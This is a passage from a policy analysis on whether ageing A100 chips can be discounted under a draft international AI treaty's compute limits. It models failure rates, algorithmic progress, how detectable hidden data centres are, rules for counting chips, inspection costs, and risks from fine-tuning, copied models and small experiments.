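A developer usually has to choose a method at the start of a run, so the chip owner does best to wait for better algorithms before training. The next table uses an assumed chip failure rate of 9% a year during the wait.

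| Years of waiting | FLOP then needed | Length of the run | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁸ | Impossible | Never |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁷ | Impossible | Never |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 7.2 years | 9.2 years |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 years | 5.1 years |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 9 months | 4.7 years |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | 3 months | 5.3 years |

The stock would therefore need less than five years to reach a capability that it could never have reached with today's methods. By then the A100s would be nearly ten years old, and only about two fifths of the original 100,000 would still work. If the owner's algorithms were always two years behind the best, reaching that capability would take about two years longer. Ageing would keep the stock safe only if algorithms nearly stopped improving or the owner could not get the improvements.

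### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row of the next table changes one feature of the 100,000-chip example and leaves the rest alone, with no algorithmic progress.

| Change | Lifetime output, FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 5 × 10²⁶ | Time to 10²⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 days | 2.2 years | Never |
| Hazard of 25% a year | 4.5 × 10²⁶ | 3 days | Never | Never |
| Stored unused for the first five years | 4.2 × 10²⁷ | 1 day | 1.4 years | Never |
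| 20% utilisation | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 3 days | 4.9 years | Never |
| 5,000 chips instead of 100,000 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 29 days | Never | Never |

None of these changes makes the stock safe under the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Even the surviving chips from a stock of 5,000 could reach that limit in a month. Ageing alone would keep a stock of five-year-old A100s below it only if the owner had started with fewer than about 36.

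The result for the middle limit is more sensitive to the hazard. At a hazard of 25%, the owner never reaches the limit, instead of reaching it in 2.2 years, but the stock's lifetime output falls only 10% short. The timing of the failures also matters. If the chips had failed at 9% a year until now and at 25% from now on, the owner would start with 64,000 working chips instead of 29,000 and reach the limit in 2.8 years. A verifier who relied on the 25% figure would therefore need evidence about the stock's past failures as well as its future ones.

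Reducing the stock to 5,000 chips changes the verdict by a wider margin, because their lifetime output is well under a third of the limit. An original stock of more than about 18,000 chips would exceed the limit. But each of the 5,000 chips would have to do as much work as in the 10²⁸ case, so algorithmic progress would reverse the result in the same 4.7 years.

Changing the assumptions about storage or utilisation doesn't change which of the three answers are "never". If chips in storage fail at 1% a year, the owner starts with about 95,000 working chips, which shortens the middle run by nearly ten months. Storage also reduces the number of chips lost while waiting. With threefold progress, an owner who kept the chips in storage until they were needed could reach today's 10²⁸-FLOP capability in about four years. Halving utilisation more than doubles the length of the middle run. *Story of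 Two GPUs* (2025) projects that large clusters may need 5–20% more hardware than they use, to cover failures. Setting aside a fifth of the chips as spares would lengthen a run by roughly a quarter, much less than halving utilisation would.

At a constant failure rate of only 3% a year, the stock's lifetime output would be 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP, so it would no longer pass the test for the highest limit. But its output would take 72 years to reach that limit. For an agreement that the parties expect to last 20 years, it makes more sense to compare the limit with what the stock could do in 20 years, about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

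The "never" in the last column also depends on the stock being no larger than the verifier believes. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think many of the other 4.5 million could be traced, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. A million five-year-old A100s could reach 10²⁸ FLOP in 4.9 years.

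### How long inspectors have

A stock that fails the lifetime test can safely be discounted only if inspectors can stop the run in time. Published estimates seem to cover what sizes of hidden data centre are detectable, but not how long it takes to find one. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them. With active concealment, they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

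The 64,000 working A100s amount to about 20,000 H100-equivalents, which is within the uncertain range. But they would be easier to find than 20,000 H100s because they would draw about 73 megawatts with cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellite images become reliable for finding data centres at around 10 megawatts, which they equate with 10,000 H100s. Ten megawatts would run only about 8,800 A100s, or 2,800 H100-equivalents. In one test they cite, a program that searches satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it.

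The survivors of a 5,000-chip stock would draw less than 4 megawatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips, so satellite images would be little help in finding the survivors.

For illustration, suppose that inspectors have an even chance each year of finding a site once it is running. The chance that they miss it until the run is finished would be:

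| Run | Length | Chance of finishing undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP, 100,000 chips | 1.5 days | 99.7% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP, 5,000 chips | 29 days | 95% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 100,000 chips | 2.2 years | 22% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 100,000 chips at 20% utilisation | 4.9 years | 3% |

Halving utilisation could matter a great deal if detection takes a year or two. For the lowest limit, detection could not plausibly be fast enough once training had begun, so inspectors would have to find the chips before anyone switched them on. The draft treaty gives its parties 120 days to locate their chips and move them into monitored sites, long enough for the stockpile to finish the forbidden run about 80 times.

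Detection also has to lead to action. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze the response to a violation, but it would have to be completed within the same days or years.

### Three ways to discount

The simplest rule is to ignore chips beyond a set age, such as five years. Inspectors would need to know only when a chip was made, and could spend their time on newer hardware. The rule does little harm if old stocks are small and the age limit is high. A thousand five-year-old A100s have a lifetime output of about 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a thirty-sixth of the highest compute limit in the proposals. Even if algorithms became three times more efficient each year, the owner would need about seven years to train a model equivalent to one that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today, with six years spent waiting for better algorithms and one spent training.

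A rule that ignores every chip over an age limit treats 1,000 old chips the same as 100,000. It can also drop an entire stock from the total overnight, even if no chip has failed. The result would be absurd under an agreement that halted chip production. Five years after the halt, the rule would count no chips anywhere in the world, although at a hazard of 9% a year most of the newest ones would still work.

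The second rule, from the draft treaty, counts chips in H100-equivalents and makes no reduction for age. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. Their unit multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it processes, so a B200 has the same score for 4-bit arithmetic as for 16-bit, and an A100 would not count for less if developers moved to shorter formats. The rule suits stored chips best, since most of them probably still work. Its weakness is that it also counts chips that have failed. After ten years of constant use at a 9% annual failure rate, the official figure for a hidden stock would be about two and a half times the true one.

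The third rule multiplies H100-equivalents by a survival fraction. It is the best of the three for estimating a stock that nobody can inspect, provided the verifier knows roughly when the owner bought the chips and how they have been kept, though verifiers rarely know the latter. The next table compares each rule's estimate for the 100,000 A100s with what would really be left.

| H100-equivalents | Five years after purchase | Ten years after purchase |
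|---|---|---|
| Still working, in constant use at a 9% hazard | 20,100 | 12,800 |
| Still working, in dry storage at a 1% hazard | 30,000 | 28,500 |
| Counted with a five-year age limit | 0 | 0 |
| Counted by speed alone | 31,500 | 31,500 |
| Counted with survival at a 3% hazard | 27,100 | 23,300 |
| Counted with survival at a 9% hazard | 20,100 | 12,800 |

If the verifier assumed a 9% hazard but the chips had been in dry storage, it would leave more than half of the stock out of its count after ten years. Those 50,000 or so A100s alone could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in two days. Even the cautious 3% hazard is too high for stored chips.

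Survival fractions are also unsuitable for registered chips, because an inspector can check whether each one works. Writing off a fixed share every year without checking would let owners remove working chips, just as false reports of failures do. The draft treaty avoids this by treating broken and surplus chips as working until officials certify their destruction, and it bans the resale of their parts without permission. It would be sensible to count declared chips by speed until somebody has verified that they no longer work, and to use survival fractions only to estimate how many undeclared chips remain. If that estimate is used to decide whether to keep searching, it should account for the possibility that chips were kept in storage.

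### What it costs to count everything

Counting old chips in full takes inspectors' time, but not a great deal of it. Shavit calculated that catching every training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP, with 90% probability and within 30 days of its end, would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. He assumed that the world had ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, the work would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

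In Shavit's formula, the number of inspections needed is roughly proportional to the total speed of the chips and inversely proportional to the size of the run. A slow chip contributes less to any forbidden run, so inspectors can check it less often. If the 64,000 working A100s were on the register and kept the logs his scheme needs, inspectors would need to examine only about 1,500 of them a year to catch a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. An equal number of H100s would require more than three times as many inspections. This discount is safe because every older chip stays in the count and could still be picked for inspection.

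However, lower limits are expensive to enforce. Cutting the limit tenfold, from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP, would raise Shavit's figure to about 2,300 inspectors. Older chips that can't keep the logs Shavit proposes would need other checks, such as cameras and power meters, or proof that they stayed switched off. An owner with a few hundred V100s might find it cheaper to accept compensation and let officials destroy the chips.

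Searching for undeclared chips is much more intrusive. A group of 51 A100s, enough to reach the draft treaty's monitoring threshold, fits in seven servers and draws about 58 kilowatts with cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary businesses also use around 0.1 megawatts. Cooling equipment would not distinguish a site of that size either, because 43% of American commercial buildings have similar air-conditioning units. A search for every group of 51 A100s would therefore mostly disturb people who had none.

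Chips that their owners scrapped before the agreement would cause false alarms. Suppose a company bought 10,000 A100s five years earlier, has 6,400 left, and kept no record of the rest. A verifier that made no allowance for failures would have to treat the missing 3,600 as a hidden stock able to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under a month, even though a 9% annual hazard rate would explain the loss. The draft treaty's rule on certified destruction can't help, because these chips were scrapped before certification began.

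Survival fractions help a verifier decide which of these gaps to investigate first. A company that can't account for 60% of its five-year-old A100s deserves attention before one that is missing 36%. Neither gap proves anything, so the verifier would want repair invoices, recyclers' receipts or interviews with technicians before making an accusation. The verifier should check any explanation for 3,600 missing chips, but could reasonably accept a plausible one for a few dozen, even though a few dozen are theoretically enough to reach the draft treaty's limit over many years.

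### Fine-tuning, copied models and experiments

The lifetime test compares a stock with one large training run, but a covert owner might use it for other purposes, such as fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. The draft treaty sets a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of models that existed before the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many had been published for anyone to download, so a covert developer could start from one.

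The 100,000-chip stock would pass this lower limit in three and a half hours. At 40% utilisation, 51 A100s would take six months. By the lifetime test, three working A100s would be enough on average, though they would need about 16 years. Ageing therefore gives almost no protection against fine-tuning, which Shavit places outside the scope of his scheme.

Another use is running a model that somebody else has trained. No FLOP total marks the point at which this becomes dangerous, so the better measure is how many copies the stock can run at once. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored in 8 bits each, takes up 400 gigabytes and fits on one server of eight 80-gigabyte A100s. The server can read the whole model from memory about 40 times a second, so each copy can hold many conversations at once and write up to 40 tokens a second in each. The 64,000 working chips could run nearly 8,000 copies.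 Ten years later, at a hazard of 9% a year, the surviving chips could still run about 3,200.

Old chips are well suited to running copies of a model. Each server can run its own copy, so the owner doesn't need the fast network that a large training run requires, and a failure stops one copy instead of the whole job. Better algorithms could also fit the same capability into a smaller model, so each server could run more copies as the hardware aged.

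Shavit points out that people can copy a finished model without detection and run it on consumer graphics cards as well as data-centre chips. If a dangerous model has already leaked, finding every old A100 would reduce the number of copies in use but could not eliminate them. Scher and colleagues want an agreement to begin before such a model exists, partly because inspectors can detect the training of a new model much more easily than the dangerous use of an existing one. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to do research that would bring superintelligence much closer. The models available to copy have improved since then, which makes it riskier to ignore older chips that could run them.

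The third use is research, where developers test new methods in many small experiments before using them in a large run. The stock could run about 25,000 experiments a year at 10²² FLOP each, the level at which the draft treaty's monitoring begins. Each would take 51 A100s about 18 days. None would come near the limit on training, although the treaty would forbid much of the research. Even 500 working A100s could run about 200 of these experiments a year. Small experiments may miss ideas that work only at large scale, but they could still contribute to the algorithmic progress that makes the rest of a hidden stock more dangerous.

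A verifier can look for this kind of research without finding the chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research, including a group aimed at covert projects. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the work, and they propose interviewing them and protecting whistleblowers. If a project uses a few hundred old accelerators in an ordinary building, interviews may work better than searching for the hardware.
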